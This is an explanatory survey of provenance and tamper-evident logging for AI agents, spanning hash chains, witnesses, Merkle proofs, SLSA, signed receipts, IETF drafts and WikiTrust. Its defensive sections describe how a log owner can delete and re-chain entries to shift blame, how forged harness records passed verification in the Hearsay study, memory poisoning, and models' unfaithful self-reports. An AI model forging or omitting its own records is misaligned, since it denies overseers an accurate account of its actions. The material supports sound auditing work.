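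The provenance graph represents an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, and each tool run or language model call as an activity. For each model call, it records the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings. It attributes the response to the agent and links each tool run to the model calls that informed it. The graph also includes conventional computing tasks and their data, so a user can trace a path from a sensor reading through a prompt to a decision, and then to whatever the decision affected.

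To capture all this, Souza and colleagues extended Flowcept, an existing open-source provenance system. It works with tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. When the tool server starts, Flowcept creates a record for the agent. The developer adds a one-line marker, called a decorator, above each tool's code so that every run of the tool stores its inputs and outputs. The developer also puts a wrapper around the code that calls the language model, which saves the prompt, the response, the model's details and, optionally, the response time. Flowcept collects these records in a central database while the workflow is running.

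The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For every layer of a part, sensors collect data, a physics model predicts the effects of possible control settings, and a program scores the options. An agent running on GPT-4o then chooses one, considering its previous decisions and the user's guidance. A print can have thousands of layers, so an early mistake may affect much of the part.

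Souza and colleagues describe five questions that the graph can answer:

- What is the complete lineage of a decision, back to the first input data?
- For a given layer, what did the agent decide, which scores did it have, and what was its reasoning?
- Which prompt and response lie behind a surprising decision?
- How did a decision influence later activities?
- Where did faulty data originate, and how did they spread?

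To answer the question about a surprising decision on layer 2, the system traces the decision to the tool run that generated it, then to the model call linked to that run, and retrieves the stored prompt and response. In the valve order, D could have traced C's summary the same way. It would have found 4.80 in the prompt and 8.40 in the response, showing that the number changed during C's step.

The other answers need more interpretation. The "reasoning" is whatever the model wrote in its response. A decision's influence is everything the system can reach by following links forward. Since each decision is an input to the next, a fault on layer 2 makes every later layer suspect, even if the agent ignored it.

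The evaluation is a demonstration, which Souza and colleagues call preliminary. It ran on a workflow that imitates the printing process, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. It showed that the graph can be used to answer all five questions. Souza and colleagues report no figures for the overhead, the share of events captured or the time users saved in finding faults. Capture also depends on the developer, because if a tool calls a model without going through the wrapper, the prompt and response are not recorded in the graph.

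### Who wrote which line of code

Programmers have recorded edits for decades with version-control systems, of which Git is the most common. Each saved version, or commit, has an author, a time and a link to the version before it. The *diff* command lists the lines that differ between two versions, and *blame* shows which commit last changed each line of a file.

The line is a convenient unit for code but a poor one for prose, because a paragraph often sits on one line. If C had saved its summary in Git, *blame* would have attributed every price in it to the same commit. *Blame* also shows only the last change to each line. If a formatting tool adjusts a line's spacing, *blame* shows the tool's commit instead of the writer's. Deleted lines don't appear, so anyone looking for lost content has to compare versions with *diff*.

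A commit usually lists a person's account as its author, even if an AI agent wrote the code. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, proposed *Agent Trace* (2026), an open format for recording whether a person or an AI wrote each part of the code. According to Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*, Cognition and Google's Jules helped to draft the format. Each record names a file and one or more ranges of lines in it. It can label a range as human, AI, mixed or unknown, name the model, and link to the conversation that produced the code.

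To find out who wrote line 50 of a file, a program uses *blame* to find the commit that last changed the line. It then looks up the Agent Trace record for that commit and file, and finds the range that contains the line. The record's line numbers refer to the file as it was at that commit. A record can also include a hash of the text in the range, which lets a program recognise the lines if they have since moved.

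Cursor supplies example software that automatically writes a record whenever a file changes, but most of the useful fields are optional. A valid record may contain only its own identifier, version and time, plus a file name, a range and the label "AI". It can omit the model, the conversation and the commit. Without the commit, the lookup described above has nothing to match.

The format is at version 0.1.0, and Cursor has left several practical problems open. The format doesn't specify where to store the records or what should happen when a developer rebases, or reapplies commits on top of a different version. Git gives the reapplied commits new identifiers, so records that use the old ones no longer point to the current commits. Jujutsu, a newer version-control system, avoids this with identifiers that stay the same after a rebase. When an agent writes a script that generates code, Cursor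 wants tools to credit that code to the agent and suggests comparing the files before and after the script runs.

Agent Trace's goals explicitly exclude assessing the quality of AI-written code. The format also records who wrote the code more than what it was derived from. D could learn which model wrote lines 42 to 67 and in which conversation, but it would have to open the conversation to see which files and web pages the model had read.

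Other tools collect similar information. According to its makers, agentdiff connects to the major coding agents and stores the agent, the model, an excerpt of the prompt and the line ranges in a signed record for each commit. Git AI's *Know what AI wrote* advertises a version of *blame* that shows the prompt behind each line. A draft specification by Birkholz and Heldt (2026), *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations*, combines file attribution with a replayable record of the session in which an agent wrote the files. All of this is recent, and adoption is at an early stage. The consultancy Thoughtworks' entry on *Agent Trace* (2026) lists the format as one to assess and reports early interest from teams that need to trace AI-made changes.

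### Observed, declared or inferred

Two records can contain the same derivation link and deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on how the link got there. Wang and colleagues distinguish three origins for links recorded from a run, which they call instrumented, declared and inferred. In the valve order, they would look like this:

| Origin | Example | What it can establish | Main weakness |
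|---|---|---|---|
| Observed by the runtime | The software around C logs that C opened the price table | What a step read and wrote | Does not show which parts mattered |
| Declared by the agent | C adds "source: price table, row 3" to its summary | What C presents as its source | Row 3 may not support the claim, or C may not have used it |
| Inferred later | A reviewer compares summary and table, or reruns C's step with a different price | Whether the table supports the price, or whether it affected it | Depends on the reviewer's method and judgement |

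Wang and colleagues rate declared links as the weakest. A model may cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a stored memory without mentioning it, and its self-reports can also be false. They count a model's written reasoning as declared too, because it is text the model produced, not an observation of the computation behind its answer. The reasoning that PROV-AGENT retrieves is therefore only a declared account of the model's reasons, even though the runtime observed the model writing it.

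A single tool may identify AI-written code in more than one way. If an editor logs an agent's change as it happens, the label "AI" is an observation. Cursor also has a dashboard that estimates the share of AI-written code. Classmethod reports that the dashboard uses signatures of changed lines, so its estimates rely on matching after the edit. The Agent Trace format has no dedicated field for how a tool determined a label, so an agent that inherits code with a range of lines marked "AI" can't tell whether the edit was logged as it happened or the label was a guess.

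### What influenced an output and what supports it

An observed log and a later judgement establish different relations. Wang and colleagues define nine relations for the record of an agent's run and sort them by the evidence each one needs. An ordinary log shows whether a step used or generated an item. Dependence concerns what would have happened otherwise, so to establish whether an output depended on an item, somebody has to rerun the step with the item removed or changed, or track the flow of information while it runs. Logging cannot establish whether an item supports a claim, because that requires comparing their contents.

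For that reason, Wang and colleagues advise against spending an audit budget on ever finer logs. Recording individual tokens instead of steps gives a developer more detail about use, but no new information about dependence or support. They recommend logging steps and spending the money on the ability to rerun them and on a consistent procedure for judging evidence.

Reruns that remove one source at a time can miss sources that matter, as the polynomial ab + c shows. If a reviewer removes either the stock list or the timetable, Kestrel still qualifies through the directory. If the reviewer removes the directory, the other two sources together still suffice. These reruns would suggest that none of the three mattered. The reviewer therefore has to remove combinations of sources, and 20 sources have about a million combinations, each of which may need several runs to average out the model's randomness.

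The difference between influence and support also affects how researchers should test defences against memory poisoning, an attack in which someone plants a false statement in an agent's memory so that the agent will act on it. Wang and colleagues warn that blocking the statement may barely change the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks. If only a few queries retrieve the statement, the answers to all the others stay the same whether the defence works or not. They recommend measuring separately whether the defence detects the false statement's influence.

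Wang and colleagues keep the two relations apart in their framework. They mark a link as a candidate when content flowed from an item to a claim but nobody has recorded whether the item supports or invalidates the claim. The link from the price table to C's summary would be a candidate until somebody compared the two prices.

### What the survey found missing

Wang and colleagues applied this framework to the 71 works in their corpus and found several gaps. Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses of it, such as verifying claims, blocking unsafe actions and recovering from errors. Systems that check claims mostly deal with retrieved documents and final answers, while systems that control tool calls often don't check whether the evidence supports a claim. None of the benchmarks they catalogued covers the complete chain. They also found hardly any reported protection against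 later changes to the records in the systems they reviewed, including PROV-AGENT.

The way the corpus was assembled limits what these findings can show. The search started from 15 well-known works and followed citations in both directions until nothing new met the criteria. Of the 71 works in the corpus, 51 are peer-reviewed papers, 17 are preprints and 3 are standards or specifications. The paper describes the corpus as curated and not exhaustive, so a system missing from it may well exist. The same researchers also judged the works, without a second independent coder, and reported no measure of agreement.

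The evidence for these gaps also varies in strength. The finding about benchmarks follows from a fixed rule applied to a table of ratings. The finding about combined uses rests on a table that lists only each system's main purpose, so Wang and colleagues claim that integration is limited, not that it is completely absent. Preprints cluster in the areas with the sharpest gaps, which are runtime enforcement, the auditing of information flows and the observation of running agents, so Wang and colleagues advise readers to give less weight to conclusions about those areas. If the records are unprotected, D can trust a derivation link only as much as it trusts whoever holds the log.

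## Showing that a record is authentic and complete

Agent D reads the history of the valve prices from a log that somebody else keeps. D can use cryptography to check fairly reliably that nobody has changed an entry and whose key signed it, but not that the log records everything that happened. To check for missing entries, D needs a second record from a party that the log's owner does not control.

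### A hash chain with three entries

Each entry in a hash chain has a fingerprint, or digest, that also covers the fingerprint of the entry before it:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(e<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>i−1</sub>)

Here e<sub>i</sub> is the content of entry i, H is the hash function and h<sub>0</sub> is a fixed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple log of this kind, which uses the standard hash function SHA-256 and starts from the word "GENESIS". SHA-256 fingerprints usually appear as 64 characters, so this table uses invented ones with four:

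| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, A saves Kestrel's page, price 4.80 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:09, B writes the table, price 4.80 | 7c1e | b92d |
| 3 | 10:15, C writes the summary, price 8.40 | b92d | 41fa |

To check the log, D recomputes the fingerprints from top to bottom. Suppose someone has changed the price in entry 2 to 8.40. D now gets, say, 5d07 for that entry instead of b92d. Whoever changed the price could also replace the stored fingerprint with 5d07, but entry 3 still lists b92d as the previous fingerprint, so the check would fail there.

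The owner of the log can get around this check because computing fingerprints requires no secret. Suppose the company that runs C also keeps the log. It deletes entry 2, changes the previous fingerprint in C's entry to 7c1e and recomputes the entry's own fingerprint as 9a63. The two remaining entries pass every check. D still sees 4.80 on the web page and 8.40 in the summary but can no longer tell whether B or C changed the price, so the company can blame B.

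### Leaving a fingerprint with a witness

D could detect the deletion using a witness, an outside party that stores a log's length and fingerprint. *halo-record*, an open-source logging tool for agents, can send a witness just the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. If the witness stored "3, 41fa" at 10:20, D will notice that the shortened log has only two entries and ends in 9a63. The company could add a harmless entry to bring the count back to three, but it could not feasibly find one that produces the fingerprint 41fa.

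D also uses the count later to find the entry to check. When the log has grown to 50 entries, D recomputes the fingerprint of entry 3 and compares it with 41fa.

A witness protects only the entries that existed at the last deposit. If the owner makes deposits at 9:00 and 17:00, it can rewrite any entry made in between until the 17:00 deposit. Another open-source log, *arcaeon ledger*, therefore measures its protection by the longest gap between deposits, not the average.

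The witness also has to be someone D has reason to trust, because a company that runs its own witness can replace the stored fingerprint along with the log.

### Signatures and Merkle trees

If every system signs its own entries, the log's owner can't alter the others' entries. The company that runs C could still leave out B's entry, but B could produce its own signed copy. Some agent memory systems, such as MemLineage, also sign their stored entries.

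A signature is more useful if it covers what a system received as well as what it produced. *Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every agent sign a hash of its input together with a hash of its output. C's signed input hash would match the table with 4.80, so the company could not claim that the table already had 8.40 when C received it. But the company holds C's key, so it could sign a replacement entry with a different input. A fingerprint stored earlier with a witness would expose the replacement.

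Checking a hash chain means recomputing it entry by entry, which becomes slow when thousands of agents share a log. A Merkle tree arranges the fingerprints so that D needs only a few of them. Suppose D's own order becomes entry 4, and let L₁ to L₄ be the fingerprints of the four entries, each computed from that entry alone. The log's software hashes them in pairs and then hashes the results:

N₁₂ = H(L₁, L₂)

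N₃₄ = H(L₃, L₄)

R₄ = H(N₁₂, N₃₄)

R₄ is called the root, and a change to any entry changes it. The log's owner signs and publishes it.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. To check B's entry, D receives the entry, L₁ and N₃₄. D computes L₂ from the entry, then N₁₂, then R₄, and compares R₄ with the published root. D doesn't need to see the other entries. In a log with a million entries, the proof is about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

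A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains all of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. When the log had three entries, its root was R₃ = H(N₁₂, L₃), because an entry without a partner moves up a level unchanged. To prove that the first three entries have not changed, the owner sends N₁₂, L₃ and L₄. D computes R₃ from N₁₂ and L₃ and compares it with the old root, then computes R₄ from all three and compares it with the new one. If the owner had deleted B's entry in the meantime, it could not feasibly find fingerprints that produce both roots.

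A transparency log is a Merkle log that outsiders can repeatedly query for such proofs. Its owner could still keep two versions, each consistent with its own earlier roots, and show one to D and the other to an auditor. *Notarized Agents* (2026), a proposal for receipts of agents' actions, therefore has witnesses sign the roots as well. An honest witness will sign only one root for any given length of the log, which makes a second version hard to pass off.

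### How a consumer checks a software package

Software developers already combine these tools to protect the path from source code to finished package. In in-toto, an open-source framework, the project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps, the keys authorised to sign for each one, and rules for the files that go in and come out. Whoever carries out a step signs an attestation, a statement of the step's inputs and outputs. Verification software then checks that every step was signed with an authorised key and that the files passed unchanged between steps. A layout for the valve order could require C's summary to start from a table that B signed.

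An attestation is worth little if the step it describes can forge it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a specification that grades this risk. Its current version, 1.2, defines four levels in the *Build* track. SLSA defines no levels for agents, so the last column of this table is only a rough equivalent.

| Level | Requirement | Main protection | Equivalent for an agent's record |
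|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None | No record |
| L1 | Provenance exists but may be incomplete and unsigned | Against mistakes | The harness writes an unsigned record |
| L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Against tampering after the build | A separate service writes and signs the record |
| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Against tampering during the build | Nothing the agent runs can reach the key or another agent's run |

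Forging a record is trivial at SLSA's L1. At L2 it takes a deliberate attack, though this may still be easy, and at L3 it requires exploiting a vulnerability, which most attackers could not do. Version 1.2 also has a Source Track for the code that goes into a build. SLSA describes level 2 of that track as focused on history and provenance, which is closer to D's problem with a table that several agents have edited.

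Developers who sign everything have to keep their private keys safe for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by using each key only once. The signer logs in with an existing identity, such as an email account or an automated build job, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key for about ten minutes. The signer signs the package and discards the key. The signature goes into Rekor, Sigstore's public Merkle log, and a timestamp shows that the certificate was valid when the package was signed.

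Before installing a package, a careful consumer does the following:

1. Compute the package's hash and compare it with the hash in the attestation.
2. Check the signature, the signer's identity and the proof that the log contains the entry.
3. Compare the build platform, the source repository and the build process with those expected for this package.

It is easy to forget to compare an attestation with what was expected. An attacker can build a changed copy of a program from a different repository and get a valid attestation that names that repository instead of the expected one. Even a package that passes all three checks may be harmful, and malicious software has already shipped with valid attestations.

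### What carries over to agents

Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees work on any content, so agents can use them unchanged. SLSA's rule that the platform should write and sign the record also applies to agents. An agent that can run commands on a machine may be able to read a signing key stored there, so the key should be kept in a separate service.

Layouts only partly carry over to agents, because a build normally goes through the same steps every time, while an agent decides during the run which tools to call and how often. A layout for agents can still specify the few steps that must occur, such as a person's approval of any order above 5,000.

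Software builds and model outputs differ most in what a rerun can show. Anyone can repeat a reproducible build and compare the hashes, and SLSA accepts a rebuild after the fact as a way to generate provenance. A model's wording varies from run to run, so a different hash would not show that anyone had cheated.

Krishnan and colleagues respond by recording two types of step. A deterministic step follows a fixed rule, such as a limit on amounts, and its entry includes a hash of the rule. An auditor can apply the rule again and compare the output. For a non-deterministic step, such as a model's answer, the entry shows only the input and output. D could therefore recalculate the cost of 1,000 valves at 5.20 to confirm that it is 5,200, but it could not check C's summary this way.

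### Open-source logs for agents

Several open-source tools now keep such logs for agents. One of them, halo-record, writes an entry for every tool call after a developer adds one line of code. It can also record model calls, data access and approvals, and import events from other monitoring software. Each entry has a tag for its origin, so D can tell events that halo-record captured itself from those it copied from another log. In Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, the tool's developer, Brian Kuan, says its users so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

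Help Net Security's *Asqav* covers a similar tool, which signs and timestamps each action and links it to the previous one. The tool's developer, João André Gomes Marques, says that verification fails if someone "tries to omit" an entry. It does fail if someone cuts an entry out of a finished chain and cannot sign the rest again, but not if the tool never signed the action. Support for records that span several agents, which the valve order would need, was still in development in April 2026.

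Signed records can also catch errors during the run. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that executes an agent's tools signs a receipt for every call. The receipt contains hashes of the input and output, the number of results, and facts such as names and prices that fixed rules extract from the output. Other software compares the model's claims with the receipts. If the model's output lists five results and the receipt records three, the check fails. The software can also detect tool calls that the model made up or left out. With a receipt for C's reading of the table, it could have compared the 8.40 in the summary with the 4.80 in the receipt before D saw either.

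All of this depends on the software that writes the receipts. If it misses a call or records one wrongly, the comparison starts from an incomplete or incorrect record.

### Actions that never reach the log

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens when the software that writes a record falsifies it. They added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and altered its harness to write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never written. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had computed the hashes from the false records.

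Records can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. If a model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model to send just one, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, it omitted replies rejected for this or one other reason, yet the saved records looked complete. Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered records from five harnesses and found that 33 were misleading, with nearly all of those 33 coming from SWE-agent.

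They also had a language model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three write their own append-only logs, and the other 13 have no such log. A model from another vendor gave the same verdict on 15 of the 16 and also found none that met the standard, but no person checked this result.

Careful readers often miss alterations too. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 records and gave readers the originals and the altered copies in separate sessions. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Three human annotators reviewed each record, and their majority vote flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

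Keeping a second, separate record worked much better. The sandbox, the closed environment in which the agents ran, logged the messages between the harness and the model and the programs that the harness started. Software then compared this log with the harness's own record to find events missing from the record and events that appeared only there, which were probably invented. Using rules fixed before the runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The agents worked on coding tasks for at most seven minutes in a controlled environment, so results may be worse for agents that run for days and use many outside services.

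Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better cryptography cannot replace the second writer. Suppose a company claims that its agent sends emails only with a person's permission, and the log records two emails, both sent with permission. The log would be the same if the agent had also sent a third email without permission and not logged it. Any rule based only on the log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, and a verdict that the evidence supports the claim would be wrong in the second. Signatures, hash chains and witnesses would not reveal the missing email, because it changes none of the fingerprints.

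This also limits what halo-record can claim. Its documentation says that completeness requires a witness, but a witness can only reveal that somebody removed or changed an entry that existed at an earlier deposit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a narrower claim for its system. The system regularly stores fingerprints on a public blockchain, which serves as the witness, and its design explicitly excludes any guarantee that all events reach the recorder.

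Disproving a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. In Zhao's example, a mail server that the agent cannot bypass records every outgoing email, and a separate server records the permissions. One email with no matching permission disproves the company's claim, provided the list of permissions is complete. To support the claim, an auditor has to match every email to a permission. If the agent's log has three emails and the mail server has four, something is wrong, but the cause may be unclear. For example, a person may have sent the fourth email from the same account.

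When an agent buys something, the seller can keep a second record. In *Notarized Agents*, the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt and puts it in a transparency log, where the agent's owner can find it. A supplier's receipt for 1,000 valves at 5.20 would show what D ordered even if D's own log had no entry. But an empty list of receipts could mean that the agent did nothing or that it used services outside the scheme. A supplier could also collude with the agent's operator to issue a false receipt.

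Incomplete logs have already hampered one investigation. Kuan told Help Net Security that Hugging Face said it could retrieve only some of the agent's logs after the July 2026 intrusion into its systems.

### Internet-Drafts and their status

Zhao notes that the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for some uses and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. Much of the work on common formats is happening at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft there, but an individual draft is a proposal, not a standard. Drafts expire after six months unless renewed.

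*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) is the most mature document. It describes how to make signed statements transparent for supply chains in general and became a Proposed Standard in June 2026. In late November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed 39 related drafts. Fifteen mentioned agents in their titles, but the working group had adopted none of them.

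Krishnan and colleagues' draft on chains of content transformations is the most directly useful to D. It requires the output hash of each entry to equal the input hash of the next, so a mismatch shows where someone changed the content without recording it. This suits a pipeline in which each step passes on one item, because an entry has only one input hash. If C had read both B's table and an old price list, it would presumably have to hash them together, and the record would lose its separate links to the two sources.

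Other drafts deal with memory. *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) proposes that the record of an action refer to the permission for it and to the state of the memory behind it. A verifier could then find that an agent made a permitted payment because of a memory that the system had marked as untrusted. *Memory Projection Records* (Ferro and Schrock, 2026) proposes a signed record of exactly which memories the software selected for a model, including their order and wording. The record is not meant to show that the model received or used those memories, and it cannot correct a false source. *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) proposes a general format for memories that outlast a single request.

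| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Birkholz and colleagues | Transparency of signed statements | Proposed Standard, June 2026 |
| AIMS | Identity, permissions and audit of agents | Working-group draft, September 2026 |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Chains of content transformations | Individual draft, expired 19 September 2026 |
| Rampalli | Permission and memory behind an action | Individual draft, expires 6 January 2027 |
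| Infantado and Leroux | Format for persistent memory | Individual draft, expires 20 January 2027 |
| Ferro and Schrock | Memories selected for a model | Individual draft, expires 4 February 2027 |

No later version of Krishnan and colleagues' draft seems to have appeared. AIMS, the AI Identity Management System, is further along than the individual drafts because a working group has adopted it, but it is also unfinished. It requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. Zhao points out that these fields include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A minimal record of D's purchase could therefore show that D placed an order but omit the supplier, quantity and price.

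### Attesting the recorder

A log's reliability also depends on the recorder, the program that writes it, and the operator could install a version that leaves out inconvenient entries. Hardware attestation can reveal this. Some processors have an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, and can sign a hash of the program running there with a key that the manufacturer certifies. D could compare this hash with the hash of the published recorder.

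D would then have to trust the manufacturer, and even a genuine recorder would miss any action that did not pass through it. The security section of Rampalli's draft includes the warning "Tamper-Evidence Is Not Honesty". For hardware attestation, the draft refers to an existing IETF architecture instead of defining its own.

A more ambitious option is a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model computed a particular output, which can convince D without revealing the model or the data. In *AFiR*, an individual draft that expires on 14 December 2026, Rotzin (2026) objects that these proofs take a long time to generate and that trusted execution environments need special hardware. Rotzin proposes signed receipts instead. These are easier to produce, but D must again trust whoever holds the signing key. Neither a zero-knowledge proof nor a signed receipt would have stopped C from writing 8.40,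 because a correctly executed model can still copy a figure wrongly.

### What the records cost

Fingerprints take up little space. Krishnan and colleagues put the storage needed for a uniform entry format, with both input and output hashes, at about 40 bytes per entry, or 40 megabytes for a million entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* aims to add less than a millisecond per event.

The hashed content takes up most of the storage. A hash of B's table can't help anyone find the wrong price unless someone has kept the table. If an agent takes 50 steps and reads 100,000 tokens at each, a full copy of its inputs comes to about 20 megabytes, assuming four bytes per token. Much of that text will repeat from one step to the next, so storing only the changes would save a lot of space.

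Logs also need maintenance. The developers of *waxseal*, another open-source log, describe a production system that began to include more fields in its hashes without marking the new format. Every old entry then failed verification, and the system falsely reported mass tampering. Waxseal avoids this by checking each old entry under the format it was written in. Keys need to be kept safe too. In *Notarized Agents*, an owner who loses a private key can never again decrypt past receipts.

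### Guessable hashes and the duty to delete

Replacing content with its hash does not always hide it. Suppose a log contains the hash of Kestrel's price alone. There are only 10,000 prices from 0.01 to 100.00, and an ordinary computer can hash them all and find the match in well under a second. Krishnan and colleagues warn of the same problem with account numbers and yes-or-no values. They recommend adding a random string, called a salt, to the content before hashing it. An outsider would then have to guess the salt as well, but D can check the hash if the log's owner gives it the salt.

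Halo-record stores hashes and short summaries of a tool's inputs and removes secrets and personal data from the summaries. According to Help Net Security, it finds this data by matching common patterns, so it may miss a password or customer number in an unusual format. Rampalli notes that the provenance of an agent's memory may also reveal which sources the agent has read, even if the log contains none of their text.

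Deletion is hard to reconcile with a log that nobody is supposed to change. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can often demand that a company erase their personal data. If the data are in a hash-chained entry, erasing them breaks the chain. Developers can avoid this by storing the data elsewhere and logging only a salted hash. After they delete the data and the salt, the chain still verifies, but the hash no longer helps anyone guess the content. Encrypting the data and later destroying the key has a similar effect. Either method has to cover every copy, and whether the remaining hash still counts as personal data is a legal question.

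The company must also delete whatever agents have made from the data, which requires a good provenance record. OpenClaw's *memory provenance* (2026), a design decision for an open-source agent, aims to let operators purge every memory derived from a particular session, person or type of source, such as all sessions that used Gmail. Its main reasons are departing employees and GDPR requests. The system keeps a lasting record of which sessions it has purged so that the operator can audit the deletion. If the company granted a GDPR deletion request from a supplier's contact person, D might find a record that a source had existed and been deleted, but it could no longer check any price that came from that source.

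## Scoring text by who wrote it and who revised it

Agent D can use a complete and authentic log to learn who changed each price and when, but it still has to decide how far to trust that price. One option is to compute a score from the history. The most fully developed such method is WikiTrust, which a team led from the University of California, Santa Cruz built for Wikipedia, where anyone can edit an article and the site keeps every version.

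WikiTrust computes two scores from the edit history alone, so no one has to rate the editors. Each editor gets a reputation score based on how their past contributions fared, and each word gets a text trust score based on who wrote it and who later revised the text around it.

### How an editor gains and loses reputation

*A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) treats every later editor of an article as a judge of the earlier ones. When B revises an article after A, A's reputation rises if B keeps A's changes and falls if B undoes them.

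To measure how much B kept, the software needs a distance between two versions of an article:

d(v, v′) = max(I, D) − ½ min(I, D) + M

I is the number of inserted words, D is the number of deleted words, and M is the number of moved words, weighted by how far they moved. A replaced word counts as one insertion and one deletion, so it adds only half a point.

Suppose A's edit turns version v<sub>i−1</sub> into v<sub>i</sub>, and v<sub>j</sub> is a later version by someone else. The quality of A's edit, as judged from v<sub>j</sub>, is

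q = (d(v<sub>i−1</sub>, v<sub>j</sub>) − d(v<sub>i</sub>, v<sub>j</sub>)) / d(v<sub>i−1</sub>, v<sub>i</sub>)

The numerator measures how much closer A brought the article to its later form. The denominator is the size of A's edit, so q runs from −1 for an edit that B undid completely to +1 for one that B kept completely. If A added a sentence of 20 words, the next editor could judge it in these ways:

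| Next editor's action | Distance from the version before A | Distance from A's version | Quality of A's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the sentence and adds 5 words elsewhere | 25 | 5 | +1 |
| Replaces all 20 words with 20 others | 20 | 10 | +0.5 |
| Deletes the sentence | 0 | 20 | −1 |

A gets credit in the second case even though none of A's words remain. Adler and de Alfaro chose the half point for replaced words because they didn't want authors to suffer when someone improved their text.

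A's reputation then changes by an amount roughly proportional to

q × (size of the edit)<sup>0.6</sup> × log(1 + R<sub>B</sub>)

where R<sub>B</sub> is B's reputation. Someone with almost no reputation can therefore do little harm to A's by deleting A's work. The software applies this rule to the next three versions. A second rule gives A credit for any new words that remain, for up to ten versions.

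Adler and de Alfaro fitted the constants to the Italian Wikipedia. The full rule for edits multiplies the first distance in q by 2.20, which makes it lenient towards slightly harmful edits. It then multiplies any negative result by 19.09, which makes it harsh towards more harmful ones. For two edits of the same size and with the same judge, the penalty for a complete reversal is almost nine times the reward for complete preservation.

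Newcomers start with a reputation of 0.1 on a scale that ends at 22,026. The starting value has to be this low because a vandal with a ruined reputation could otherwise raise it by opening a new account. As a result, the system cannot distinguish an expert on her first day from a proven vandal.

Because the scores depend on edits, attacking a rival is also risky. An editor can only undo a rival's work, not give the rival a bad rating, and the editor's own reputation falls if later editors restore that work.

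### How a word gets its trust

Adler, Chatterjee and colleagues (2008), in *Assigning Trust to Wikipedia Content*, use these reputations to score individual words. Their scale runs from 0 to 9, but a scale from 0 to 1 is easier to follow. When an editor of reputation r saves a new version, the software compares it with the old one and makes an edit list of the words that the editor inserted, deleted or moved. It then updates the trust t of each word:

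1. A new word starts at c<sub>l</sub> × r.
2. At the ends of a moved block or beside a cut, trust moves towards the level of new text. A word k places from the edge gets t + (c<sub>l</sub>r − t)e<sup>−c<sub>e</sub>k</sup>.
3. If a word's trust is now below r, it rises to t + (r − t)c<sub>r</sub>. If it is already at r or above, it stays the same.
4. Words in a paragraph that the editor changed get a second increase of the same form, with c<sub>p</sub> in place of c<sub>r</sub>.

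The third step treats an editor who leaves a word in place as having approved it. Each revision raises the word's score only part of the way to that editor's reputation, so a word needs several reputable editors to reach a high score.

Adler and colleagues chose the constants using 100 training articles. They looked for values that gave most text high trust but gave low trust to text that editors were about to delete.

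| Constant | Effect | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| c<sub>l</sub> | Share of the author's reputation that new text receives | 0.4 |
| c<sub>r</sub> | Increase when a more reputable editor leaves text in place | 0.2 |
| c<sub>p</sub> | Further increase in an edited paragraph | 0.2 |
| c<sub>e</sub> | How fast the edge effect fades | 2 |

Now take one sentence through three editors, leaving out the extra step for edited paragraphs:

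| Editor | Reputation | Calculation | Trust of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 0.8 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, then 0.32 + (0.8 − 0.32) × 0.2 | 0.416 |
| First reviser | 0.9 | 0.416 + (0.9 − 0.416) × 0.2 | 0.513 |
| Second reviser | 0.3 | None, because 0.3 is below 0.513 | 0.513 |

The author's sentence would start at 0.493 with the extra step. Without it, the sentence would start at 0.416 and need eight revisions by editors of reputation 0.9 to rise above 0.8.

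The edge effect makes deletions visible. If an editor with a reputation of 0.8 cuts a sentence from a passage with a trust of 0.9, the trust of the words on either side of the cut drops to 0.416, the same as new text. The words one further out have a trust of about 0.82. WikiTrust shows low trust as an orange background, so readers see a small orange mark where the sentence used to be.

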